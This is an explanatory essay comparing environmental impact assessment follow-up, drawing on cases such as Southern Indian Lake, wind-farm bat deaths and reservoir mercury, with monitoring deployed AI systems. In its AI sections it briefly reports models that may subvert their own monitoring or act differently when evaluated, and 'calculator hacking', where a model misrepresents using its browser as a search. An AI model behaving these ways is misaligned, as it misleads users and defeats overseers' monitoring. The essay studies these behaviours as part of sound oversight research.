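# Monitoring deployed AI systems for effects no one predicted

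## What unpredicted effects are and who looks for them

In 1976 the power company Manitoba Hydro dammed the outlet of Southern Indian Lake, in northern Canada. The dam raised the water by three metres and diverted most of the lake's outflow south to the company's power stations. Two assessments had forecast that the lake's whitefish would recover from the disturbance. By 1982 the catch had lost its export grade, and the lake's commercial fishery, the largest in northern Manitoba, was collapsing.

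An unpredicted effect is a consequence of a project or system that no prior assessment forecast, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Environmental regulators and ecologists have spent about fifty years trying to detect such effects from dams, mines, wind farms, and forest and fishery management. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems took up the problem much later. They test systems before release, but mostly under controlled conditions, and real use involves people, tasks and workplaces that no test included.

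### Four kinds of unpredicted effect

The fishery was one of several surprises at the lake, which together cover the main ways a forecast can fail. In *Raising the Level of a Subarctic Lake*, Lehman compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

Assessors sometimes leave out effects they could have predicted. Before the flooding, fishermen kept their catch at export grade by working only the best basins of the lake, because whitefish elsewhere were darker and often carried tapeworm cysts. The assessors expected yields on the traditional grounds to fall, but they did not consider what the fishermen would catch if they had to fish elsewhere. R. E. Hecky, one of the forecasters, later reviewed the failure with his colleagues. By Lehman's account, they seem to have blamed themselves, since they already had the information they needed to predict the problem.

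Other effects are predicted but greatly underestimated. Everyone expected the lake's shores to erode, but the old shoreline was mostly bedrock, and raising the lake three metres put the water against frozen clay. *Ecological Effects of Hydroelectric Development in Northern Manitoba, Canada* (Bodaly, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1984) describes a repeating cycle in which the water melted the permafrost, the bank slumped, a storm carried off the debris, and the melting began again. In places the shore retreated by up to 12 metres a year, and researchers later estimated that it would need at least 35 years to stabilise. Severe erosion began as soon as the water passed its natural range, and a higher dam would have done only slightly more harm. Manitoba Hydro had originally wanted to raise the lake by ten metres, and chose three partly because the first assessment assumed that damage would grow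 in proportion to the rise.

A third source of surprise is that people and animals change what they do. When the currents shifted, the whitefish moved, and the catch for a given effort on the old grounds fell by about half. For several years the fishermen fished harder and moved into the poorer basins, although the forecasters had expected marginal fishermen to give up. Compensation payments from Manitoba Hydro covered what would otherwise have been a loss. Low-grade fish, previously an insignificant part of the catch, came to make up between 12% and 72% of it in summer. An assessor can model water and sediment very well and still miss an effect like this, because it depends on decisions people make after the project has changed their circumstances.

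Finally, some effects could not have been predicted from existing knowledge. The flooded soils were not rich in mercury, but the mercury they released built up in pike and walleye until the fish exceeded the Canadian limit for sale. *Post-Impoundment Increases in Fish Mercury Levels in the Southern Indian Lake Reservoir* (Bodaly and Hecky, 1979) reported the rise three years after the flooding. Bodaly et al. (2007) credit work on Manitoba's reservoirs, beginning with a 1973 report, with first showing that making a reservoir raises mercury in fish. That finding was therefore not available for the lake's first assessment, in 1970. The case is less clear for the second assessment, in 1975, and Hecky and his colleagues also counted mercury among the things they might have worked out. Whether an effect was unknowable or overlooked depends on when the forecast was made, and hindsight makes an unknowable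 effect look like one that was overlooked.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better checklist would have helped with the grade of the fish, and better measurements of frozen shores would have helped with the erosion. For mercury, the only remedy in 1970 was to keep measuring after the water rose.

### Assessment, follow-up and adaptive management

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study, usually required by law, that forecasts a project's effects before the authorities approve it. The model is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Yang (2019), in *The Emergence of the Environmental Impact Assessment Duty*, found that at least 183 of 197 jurisdictions had adopted the duty. An agency first screens the proposal for effects that might be significant. If it finds any, it decides which effects and alternatives the study must cover, a step called scoping.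 Analysts then gather evidence and draft the assessment, members of the public comment on the draft, and an official decides on the project. American law requires the official to consider the findings but not to choose the least harmful option. Many effects go unpredicted because they are left out during scoping. They get no forecast, so a monitoring plan based on the forecasts will miss them too.

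*EIA follow-up* (Morrison-Saunders, Marshall and Arts, 2007) defines follow-up as monitoring, evaluating, managing and communicating a project's effects after approval. Monitoring collects data, before the project as well as after it. Evaluation compares the data with standards, predictions or expectations. Management means deciding how to respond to the findings and acting on them, and communication means informing the people with a stake in the project. A later revision, *Impact Assessment Follow-up* (Arts and Morrison-Saunders, 2022), adds governance, the arrangements that make the other parts happen. The company behind the project normally carries out or pays for most of the work, on the principle that the polluter pays. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024) also describes follow-up by regulators,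 local communities, Indigenous peoples and independent experts.

Unexpected consequences are a minor part of these principles. Under the first of the 15, follow-up should have stated objectives. Under the eleventh, it "would ideally" also reveal unexpected consequences. A follow-up programme at Southern Indian Lake could have met all its stated objectives without testing any fish for mercury.

Adaptive management gives surprise a larger role: managers use each action to test their beliefs about the system, and change course on the results. Holling set out the method in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, explains it for officials. Scientists, managers and people with conflicting interests meet in a workshop and build a rough computer model of the ecosystem. Specialists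 then fill the gaps the model has exposed, and the group reconvenes to try out policies on the improved version. Once the managers have chosen a policy, they monitor its results and revise both policy and model. IIASA justifies the method on the grounds that nobody can foresee all, or even most, of the results of an environmental programme. Many practitioners now use the term more loosely. Arts and Morrison-Saunders apply it to any flexible approach in which managers adjust their protective measures after seeing monitoring data. This looser approach is useful, but a manager who only reacts to bad results can fix a problem without learning why it arose.

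### Monitoring AI systems in use

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system and its effects once it is in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). They held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They give monitoring three purposes: to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to identify unexpected consequences of putting AI into new or changing settings. Two of the three concern the unforeseen, to which the EIA principles give much less weight.

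Rao and colleagues sort the work into six categories.

| Category | Question | A concern from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How to detect that a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Speed and downtime |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | How well people and AI perform together over time |
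| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Whether a model subverts its own monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Use outside the developer's acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Side effects that monitoring at the system would miss |

The last category, "large-scale impacts", is narrower than its name suggests. To keep the survey manageable, Rao and colleagues confined it to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They left out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. The category therefore covers measuring properties of the system that have wide consequences, but excludes many of the consequences themselves. That limit is defensible for a survey of engineering practice, but at Southern Indian Lake it would have included the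 water level and left out the fishermen's income. The survey also collects practitioners' opinions and difficulties, such as missing standards and cost, but does not test which methods work.

NIST has since turned to incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use.) An incident is something a person can date and report, and a slow change in how thousands of people do their jobs may never produce one.

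Responsibility for monitoring AI systems is less settled than it is for dams. A system's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the one that puts it to use. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) gives developers the task of watching for instability and for drift, a gradual change in how the software performs. Hospitals and clinics, as deployers, check that the software is safe in their daily work. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after release. Participants in the NIST workshops still listed "Who should do monitoring?" as an open question.

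### How far a dam resembles an AI system

Forecasts fail for similar reasons in both fields. The lake's scientists had to reason from reservoirs in temperate and tropical regions, or from deep Siberian ones, because nobody had studied a shallow lake with shores of frozen clay. AI developers reason from test environments to workplaces. In both cases, a community then responds to the change. The remedies are also similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after release as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for emerging risks, which an EIA practitioner would recognise as evaluation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow the principles of adaptive management.

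The first problem with the comparison is that an AI system has no fixed site. Ecologists could map Southern Indian Lake, sample it basin by basin and look for similar lakes that the project had not touched. Thousands of organisations may start using an AI system in the same month, which makes it hard to find people it has not reached.

Deployed AI systems also change while people are studying them. Manitoba Hydro has held the lake near its new level since 1976, so measurements from 1977 and 1982 concern the same dam. By contrast, a clinical AI system changes whenever someone updates its model, instructions or tools, and even when the record templates it reads change, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out. A trend measured over a year may therefore combine data from several different systems.

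AI products also spread and change quickly. Planning for the Manitoba diversion went back to the 1950s, whereas a software release can reach all its users in weeks. The mercury report took three years and the downgrading of the fishery took six, and few AI products stay the same for that long. Fast growth also makes simple incident counts misleading. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that incidents had risen but use had risen much faster, so harm per use had fallen.

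AI is much easier to monitor than the lake in one respect, because an AI product can record nearly every request and response as it happens. Researchers at the lake had to survey eroding banks at 20 sites and trace whitefish by genetic markers. Deployers can also monitor a model's internal computations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But logs rarely show what users did after they received a response. Another difficulty, which lakes don't pose, is that some models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect an evaluation.

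### An invented example: visit notes at 40 clinics

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that drafts visit notes from the conversation between doctor and patient, and a group of 40 clinics adopts it. The doctor corrects each draft and signs it for the medical record. Together the clinics handle 100,000 visits a month, an average of 2,500 each. In its risk assessment before the launch, the group lists only factual errors in the notes and leaks of private information. Staff therefore check a sample of notes for mistakes and audit who has opened the files.

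Those checks could work perfectly and still miss changes in how doctors and patients behave. Doctors might start to speak their findings aloud so that the software picks them up, and patients might hold things back because a microphone is on. Neither change is a factual error or a privacy leak. If such a change led to a worse decision in one visit in a thousand, there would be 100 worse decisions a month across the group but only two or three at a typical clinic, where nobody would have much reason to notice.

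The basic terms of monitoring apply to the clinics like this:

| Term | Meaning | At the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted monitoring | Measuring chosen quantities in order to answer a question stated in advance | Counting factual errors in a sample of notes to see whether the rate is rising |
| Open-ended monitoring (ecologists call it surveillance monitoring) | Measuring many things without a stated hypothesis, in case something changes | Tracking visit length, prescriptions, referrals and complaints with no particular fear in mind |
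| Baseline | A record of conditions before the project or system arrived, against which people measure change | The same figures for the year before the launch |
| Comparison group | Similar places or people that the project or system has not reached | Similar clinics outside the group that still write their own notes |
| Indicator | A quantity that people measure repeatedly because it stands for something that matters | The share of drafts that doctors sign unedited, as a sign of how closely they read |
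| Corroboration | Using existing data to confirm or reject a suspicion that arose elsewhere | Searching the prescription records after a nurse reports an odd pattern |
| Trigger | A value of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a named person must take a named action | If doctors sign more than 90% of a month's drafts unedited, the medical director must order a review |

The company, as developer, can see the drafts and the doctors' corrections. The clinic group, as deployer, has the records of appointments, prescriptions and complaints. If finding an effect requires comparing the two sets of records, the company and the clinics must first agree to share data.

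## What audits of environmental forecasts found

Southern Indian Lake is one example of how forecasts can fail, but we can't tell from a single lake how often they do. A few researchers have tried to find out by comparing assessors' forecasts for finished projects with what happened, a practice called post-auditing. Dipper (1998) reviewed the literature and concluded that the practice was not widespread. The main audits all found that many forecasts were wrong and many more could not be tested, but they found hardly any effects that the assessors had missed altogether.

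How the auditors reached that finding matters because, if it is sound, open-ended monitoring would reveal little more, and an organisation could safely spend nearly all its effort checking the risks on its own list.

### Culhane's audit of 29 American projects

In the decade after 1970, US federal agencies wrote more than 10,000 environmental impact statements, the documents in which they report an EIA. Paul Culhane audited a sample of them for a conference whose papers Environment Canada published as *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). He drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 projects that agencies had carried out, preferring those with about five years of later data. The projects included a dam, several highways, a nuclear power station, housing developments and the master plan for a national park.

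Culhane's team extracted every passage about the projects' future consequences, which gave 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Almost two-thirds used only words.

Field teams then checked 239 impacts. They relied on existing records rather than taking their own measurements, and found adequate quantified data for 53% of the impacts. Only nine of those data sets were biological. For the other impacts, the teams used documents, interviews and yes-or-no facts, such as whether an agency had kept a promise to limit damage. They also held 120 interviews with people who knew the projects, partly to ask about significant effects the statements had missed.

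| What happened, compared with the forecast | Impacts |
|---|---|
| Close to the forecast | 65 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| Larger or smaller than forecast | 35 |
| Some effect forecast, none clearly visible in the data | 18 |
| Plainly inconsistent with the forecast | 15 |
| Badly understated in the statement | 5 |
| Not anticipated at all | 3 |
| Other (obvious, disputed, too early to judge, and so on) | 34 |

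The 64 vague forecasts were hard to judge. A typical one concerned Shepard Park, a group of apartment blocks in St Paul, Minnesota. In 1977 the US housing department noted that school enrolment was falling and forecast that the school system had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students" from the development. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time, down from almost 600 seven years earlier. Enrolment levelled off in 1978, but that was before anyone had moved in, and the first buildings held luxury apartments and homes for the elderly. Culhane could not call the forecast wrong, because anything from a further fall in enrolment to a doubling would have fitted it.

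Forecasts without numbers can also be tested. In its statement on Newington Forest, a Virginia suburb beside a police firing range, the same department said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 military police hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets, and Culhane rated the forecast inconsistent.

Peter Duinker, in the same Environment Canada volume, argued that a forecast is better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable, because people learn from errors only if they can detect them. His example was New Brunswick, where the government made forest companies preserve most of the mature woodland in which deer spend the winter. Officials could check that the companies complied, but not whether the rule helped the deer, because nobody had forecast how many there would be. Culhane disagreed with Duinker and defended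 the Shepard Park sentence as perfectly sensible. It probably was for an official deciding whether to approve some apartments, but Duinker has the better argument for anyone trying to detect surprises, since an outcome can be surprising only if the forecast ruled it out.

Two of the three unanticipated impacts were minor and beneficial. Dredging in Tacoma Harbour, Washington, caused the third by stirring toxic substances back into the water. Nobody suspected this until later studies showed that the sediment was toxic. Four of the five understated impacts were harmful. In one case, a commenter from the US Environmental Protection Agency had predicted the effect, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the project, had flatly denied it.

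### Audits in Britain, Australia and South Africa

The largest British audit had similar results. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to check 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 they could audit, they judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly so and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague, or the outcome depended on time. They found only six unpredicted impacts.

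The 79% excludes every prediction that nobody could check, and the 383 successes are fewer than half of the 865 predictions the assessors made. Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) reports an average accuracy of 44% for predictions that were quantified, important and testable. Accuracy was lower where the damage turned out worse than forecast. An average accuracy score is not directly comparable with a share of predictions that came true, but Buckley's figure does suggest that vague wording makes the other results look better than they should.

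Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson, also writing for Environment Canada, found it harder to audit four British projects: two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir. They identified 791 predictions but could audit only 94, of which 44 proved accurate. At the Redcar steelworks, design changes after the assessment made 160 of 220 predictions obsolete. At the Flotta oil terminal, 395 of 459 predictions depended on conditions that never arose, often an oil spill in particular weather.

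They also asked whether the assessments had identified every impact known to have occurred, and found that some were missing, though they don't say how many. Most of the missing impacts happened away from the site, for instance where contractors dug up gravel and stone for the construction. A few were direct effects of the project. In those cases the assessors had identified each factor involved but failed to connect them, much as the Manitoba forecasters did with the fishermen and the darker whitefish.

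A more recent audit found a higher proportion of unpredicted impacts. In *Effective Impact Prediction*, Molefe studied two power stations and a pumped-storage scheme built by the South African power company Eskom, using compliance audits, interviews and aerial photographs up to 2016. Nine percent of the impacts that occurred had not been forecast. Most of these affected water or air, and Molefe thought they were local, temporary and minor.

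The gap between 9% and the earlier results comes partly from different denominators. Culhane's three unanticipated impacts are about 1% of 239, the number of impacts his teams chose to investigate. If they had checked twice as many forecasts, the same three impacts would have been half as large a share, even though the forecasters had missed just as many. Molefe divided by the impacts that actually occurred, which is the right denominator, although it includes only impacts that someone noticed.

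### Why the auditors found so few surprises

One explanation is that assessors list nearly everything. The 29 statements in Culhane's sample covered 188 distinct types of impact, and Molefe suspected that consultants predict many impacts to reduce the risk of leaving one out. Practitioners tend to accept this explanation. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, considers it rare for an assessment to miss an impact completely but common for one to misjudge an impact's size. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a 2024 study of Indian assessments, likewise rated identifying impacts as the least troublesome step, but it relied on the assessment reports, which cannot show what their writers overlooked.

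In *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component*, Read (1994) used ten years of wildlife monitoring at Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, to evaluate its original impact statement. The statement had listed over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there. It did less well on mammals, whose populations were sparse and erratic. Read started with the species recorded and checked whether the statement had listed them, which is the right way to find what a forecast missed. But listing the species at a site is much easier than predicting how a mine will affect them.

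The other explanation is that the auditors could not have seen most of the effects missing from the forecasts. They started from lists of forecasts and looked for data to check them, and the data came largely from agencies that had used the same expectations to decide what to measure. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson describe how planners can cause this problem by placing monitoring stations where they expect an effect. If the effect occurs elsewhere and can be detected only through statistical analysis, the stations miss it, "giving a false impression of the accuracy of predictions".

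Several details of Culhane's audit fit this second explanation. Studies made after the impact statement revealed the harm at Tacoma, and a harbour without such studies would have counted as a success. The people who coded the forecasts had passed over three of the five understated impacts. Culhane tried to look beyond the list by conducting 120 interviews, which are the main reason to take his result seriously. Still, that is about four interviews per project, and people can report only what they have noticed. Householders could report bullets for that reason, but nobody at Southern Indian Lake could have seen mercury in a fish.

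An audit that only checks forecasts can miss every effect no one predicted. Suppose the risk assessment for the 40 clinics had forecast factual errors in no more than 2% of notes and no privacy leaks. A year later, an auditor finds errors in 1.5% of notes and no leaks, and rates both forecasts accurate. Meanwhile, patients are withholding information because of the microphone, and doctors are making 100 worse decisions a month. The audit would record neither problem, because the risk assessment didn't forecast them.

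The evidence indicates that assessors seldom leave out an effect that is conspicuous, close to the project and visible within a few years. The audits provide almost no evidence on whether assessors miss slow, distant or invisible effects. Field ecologists surveyed about their own research have described surprises as common.

### Evidence that would settle the question

If assessors list nearly everything, looking harder should not turn up many more surprises. Scientists who took measurements at Southern Indian Lake for years found four effects that had been missed or badly underestimated, compared with eight across all of Culhane's projects. The lake became a well-known case because it went wrong, so the comparison is unfair. A fair test would study randomly chosen projects just as intensively. Culhane knew of a model for such intensive study, a Wisconsin power station where university scientists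 had begun measuring before the plant was finished. He chose existing records instead because they let him cover many kinds of impact at moderate cost.

A cheaper test uses two independent searches to estimate how many effects remain undiscovered. At the clinics, one team could start from the risk assessment and the software's logs, while a second interviewed nurses and patients without seeing the first team's list. If the first team finds 12 effects and the second finds 10, with 6 in common, the first team has found 60% of the second team's effects. Its own 12 are therefore perhaps 60% of a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about four. With only 2 in common, the same calculation gives a total of 60, and most of the effects are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up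 in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if some effects are hard for both teams to find, so a large overlap is weaker evidence that few effects remain than a small overlap is that many do.

A third option, which is possible with AI systems but not with dams, is to plant examples of an unlisted problem in a set of logs, ask reviewers to look for anything unusual, and count how many of the planted examples the reviewers catch.

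### Scoring an AI developer's forecasts

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing its safety tests and the risks that remain. It is the AI industry's closest equivalent to an environmental impact statement, and it also mixes testable and untestable claims.

OpenAI has begun to make forecasts that it can check. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind becomes the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

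Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. The forecasts were informative about which problems would become more or less common, but overall they did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was still useful because it led them to the likely cause, a mismatch between the simulation and the real product, which they could never have traced from a statement that the risk was low.

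The statements below show the range. The first three come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and concern GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Statement | Could anyone score it later? |
|---|---|
| About 8.6 in every 100,000 turns in real use would violate the harassment policy | Yes, by running the same grader on real traffic |
| Disallowed content will be about as common as with GPT-5.5 | Partly: the card does not define how large a difference would refute it |
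| A forecast rise in sexual content "does not materially change the model's overall risk profile" | No: no observation would count against it |
| Astra is "a significant step forward in model alignment" | No, for the same reason |
| Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks | Not as it stands, because it reports a finished test. It would become a forecast if OpenAI predicted the same ratio for real use |

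The harassment forecast implies about 60 violations in a sample of 700,000 turns. If the forecast is right, chance variation would usually leave the count between 45 and 75. The method's own errors can be larger than that. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a harassment rate of 36.5 per 100,000, but the real rate was 63.4. Even with this forecast, a developer should therefore say beforehand which weeks of traffic will be used to test it and how large an error will count as a failure.

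The measuring method must also stay the same until the results are in. OpenAI changed its simulation after publishing the GPT-5.5 card and then conceded that it could not fairly validate the card's estimates. The Redcar predictions could not be validated either after the steelworks changed, and AI products change far more often than steelworks. OpenAI could have validated its estimates by running the old simulation alongside the new one for a few weeks.

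Williams and colleagues also tried to test for unlisted problems, which scoring the listed ones does not detect. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. Anything that common would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least 10 times. They assumed that their automated audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared 10 times or more, and the audit found none. The result depends on that assumption, and the only evidence for it is that the audit picked out one behaviour, calculator hacking, from older data after people already knew about it. Planting examples in the data would measure how much the audit misses. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card six days after publishing it, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable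 across settings.

Choosing which traffic to study leaves some effects unobserved, as choosing where to put a monitoring station does. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A note-writing assistant at a group of clinics would probably be excluded, so the clinics could not treat the published rates as forecasts for their own notes. The grader also labels only the model's replies, so its rates would not show if patients had started to say less.

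## How unpredicted environmental effects were discovered

Doak and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics*, asked 115 established field ecologists whether they had ever met a major surprise in their own research. They defined a surprise as a large, unanticipated change in the numbers of one or more species, caused by a process nobody had suspected. Of the 58 who replied, 52 had met at least one, and some had never published it. Forty-six of the 52 thought they could explain the surprise afterwards.

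Doak and colleagues divide surprises into three classes. A dynamic surprise is an unexpected change over time, and a pattern surprise is an unexpected arrangement, such as a difference between two places that ought to be alike. An intervention surprise happens when people alter an ecosystem and it responds unexpectedly. Dams and wind farms produce intervention surprises, but the other two classes also matter when monitoring a project, because an unrelated change can be mistaken for an effect of the project.

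The survey has weaknesses. Half the ecologists did not reply, and those who had seen a surprise were probably more likely to. If none of the 57 who did not reply had ever seen one, the share of ecologists who had would fall from 90% to 45%. The survey's definition of a surprise also covers only a species' population size, so mercury in fish would not count. And being able to explain a surprise afterwards does not mean that anyone could have predicted it.

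A bigger problem is that the survey counts ecologists who have ever had a surprise, rather than studies that produced one. If each ecologist had run 20 studies and 11% of studies produced a surprise, about 90% of ecologists would still have had at least one. Culhane's three unanticipated impacts came from at most three of his 29 projects, or about 10%. The survey and the audits could therefore both reflect the same rate per study, even though their results look contradictory.

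Individual cases are useful for learning how unpredicted environmental effects come to light. *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) divides the process into discovery, forming a hypothesis, corroboration and response. Discovery is when someone first notices that something is wrong. Corroboration comes later and often depends on different people and data.

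### Bats at a West Virginia wind farm

In 2002 a developer built the Mountaineer Wind Energy Center, with 44 turbines, on Backbone Mountain, a forested ridge in West Virginia. Environmental groups and wildlife agencies had worried about birds. *A Study of Bird and Bat Collision Fatalities* (Kerns and Kerlinger, 2004) cites two studies that Kerlinger did before the permit, both about birds. He had concluded that the turbines were unlikely to cause them biologically significant harm.

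In 2003 searchers looked for carcasses by walking in widening circles around each turbine, out to 60 metres. They completed one round in late July and found no bats. In mid-August, before the next round, the maintenance crews noticed large numbers of dead bats. By November searchers had collected 475 dead bats and 69 dead birds. More than 90% of the bats were found between 18 August and 30 September.

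Maintenance workers had also made a report in May, when they told searchers about a heap of dead birds near turbine 23. The searchers had arrived that foggy morning and started at the northern end of the site, as planned. They collected 27 birds near turbine 23, around the neighbouring turbines and inside a substation, where bright sodium lamps had apparently drawn migrating birds in the fog. The operator turned the lamps off, and nothing similar happened again. The searchers would have reached turbine 23 within a couple of days anyway, but the workers' report in August mattered more because no search was under way then.

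Kerns and Kerlinger estimated how many bats had died by correcting for carcasses that searchers missed or scavengers removed. Searchers found only 8 of 29 dead birds put out as a test. Scavengers removed a carcass after 6.7 days on average. The corrected estimate was 2,092 dead bats, with a 90% range of about 1,400 to 4,000. Kerns and Kerlinger warned that bats were probably easier to find than birds and probably lasted longer on the ground, which would make the true figure lower.

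Announcing the bat deaths took longer than finding the carcasses. Young sat on the committee that reviewed the monitoring. In *Backbone Mountain Windmills a Threat to Birds?*, written that autumn for a local conservation group's newsletter, he could give an exact count of dead birds but only unofficial reports of "perhaps hundreds" of dead bats. Kerlinger, who was not a bat specialist, had passed the information to a state biologist. The committee and its reports had been set up around birds, so nobody had arranged how to announce a finding about anything else.

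By then, ornithologists had found dead bats at several American wind farms, usually in small numbers, and a survey at a Tennessee site had estimated 28.5 bat deaths per turbine per year. Kerlinger's studies date from 2000, before the Tennessee survey, so the omission was easier to excuse than it would have been two years later.

It took a new study to confirm the finding. Shoenfeld, who had helped calculate the 2003 estimates, considered the original search method too limited because it was designed for birds, according to his paper *Windmills Still Killing Bats*. In 2004 a cooperative of conservationists, government agencies and the wind industry searched more often, at Mountaineer and at a second wind farm, in Pennsylvania. In six weeks they found 466 dead bats at Mountaineer and 290 at the Pennsylvania site, and the daily numbers at the two sites rose and fell together. One Mountaineer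 turbine was idle throughout, and no dead bats were found beneath it, compared with an average of about ten under each of the others. This suggests that the moving blades were killing the bats, although a single turbine is weak evidence because the counts for individual turbines in 2003 had ranged from 1 to 34.

### Mercury in the La Grande reservoirs

The La Grande complex in northern Quebec is a chain of hydroelectric reservoirs that the power company Hydro-Québec built on land where the Cree hunt and fish. According to the editorial *The James Bay Hydroelectric Project*, nobody carried out a formal environmental assessment before the first phase. Therefore, strictly speaking, every effect of that phase was unpredicted.

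Hydro-Québec nevertheless looked for mercury from the start. IEA Hydropower's *Public Health*, a case study that gives the company's side, describes the problem as "virtually unknown" when the project began. Shortly before the first reservoir filled, reports appeared of high mercury in fish from reservoirs elsewhere. The company measured mercury in the local fish before the flooding so that it could learn whether the same thing happened at La Grande.

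The rise in mercury was clear within a few years, but news of it took longer to reach everyone who needed to know. *Mercury Studies among the Cree of Eeyou Istchee* (Schoen and Robinson, 2005) reports that the company filled the LG-2 reservoir in 1979, that regular monitoring began in 1981, and that the hospital department that tested the Cree for mercury learned of a sharp increase in the fish in autumn 1983. The study also reports that the Cree, the company and the Quebec government signed an agreement on the problem in 1986. IEA Hydropower maintains that the company informed the Cree as soon as monitoring revealed a significant increase. The two accounts are consistent if the increase became clear only in 1983.

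Doctors were already testing the Cree for mercury from another source, the factories that made chlorine for paper mills. In 1971 the federal health department had found that 22 of 401 people had blood mercury levels above its risk threshold. Those tests gave health authorities a record of human exposure from before the reservoirs existed, although nobody had collected it for that purpose.

Hydro-Québec's *Environmental Monitoring at the La Grande Complex* (2013) covers more than 45,000 fish samples from 1978 to 2012. Mercury in the fish rose to two to eight times its natural level. In predatory fish, it peaked 7 to 14 years after the reservoirs were filled, at three to nine times the Canadian limit for sale, and generally took 20 to 30 years to return to normal. A five-year follow-up programme would have detected the rise but ended before mercury peaked in these fish.

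The company's sampling stations on both sides of the LG-2 dam also revealed an effect that a study of the reservoirs alone would have missed. Whitefish do not normally eat other fish, so they carry less mercury than predators. Just below the dam, however, large whitefish had started to eat small fish that were easy prey after passing through the turbines. Mercury in whitefish half a metre long peaked at 2.14 milligrams per kilogram there, compared with 0.69 in the reservoir above.

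### Contamination near Alberta's oil sands

Companies have mined the oil sands along Alberta's Athabasca River since 1967, before Canada had environmental assessments. The river cuts through natural deposits of bitumen, a heavy tar, so some oil compounds would enter the water even without mining. People had suspected for years that the mines were adding more of these compounds. The industry-funded Regional Aquatics Monitoring Program had sampled the river and its tributaries since 1997 but had not established that the mines were doing so.

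Erin Kelly, David Schindler and colleagues used a single year of fieldwork to show that Alberta's oil sands industry was releasing pollutants. In 2008 they collected snow, which stores a winter's fallout from the air, and compared water upstream and downstream of the mines. Their 2009 paper reported that oil compounds were building up in the snow within 50 kilometres of the plants that process bitumen. River erosion could not explain these deposits. A second paper, in 2010, reported that the industry was also releasing 13 toxic elements. Near or downstream of the mines, seven of these exceeded Canadian or Albertan guidelines for protecting aquatic life.

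This was less of a surprise than the bats, because people already had a hypothesis and a programme with years of data. But the programme had no measurement that could separate the industry's contribution from the river's own. Industry funding may explain that gap, but Kelly and her colleagues sampled in different places as well as having different funders, so this one case can't show which difference mattered.

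### Changes with no single project behind them

Acid rain and the two wildlife diseases below were not effects of any one project, so no assessor had been asked to forecast them. They also had no known starting date or boundary. An operator can measure fish before filling a reservoir, but nobody can schedule measurements just before an unknown disease arrives. General records that people already keep are often the only evidence of earlier conditions.

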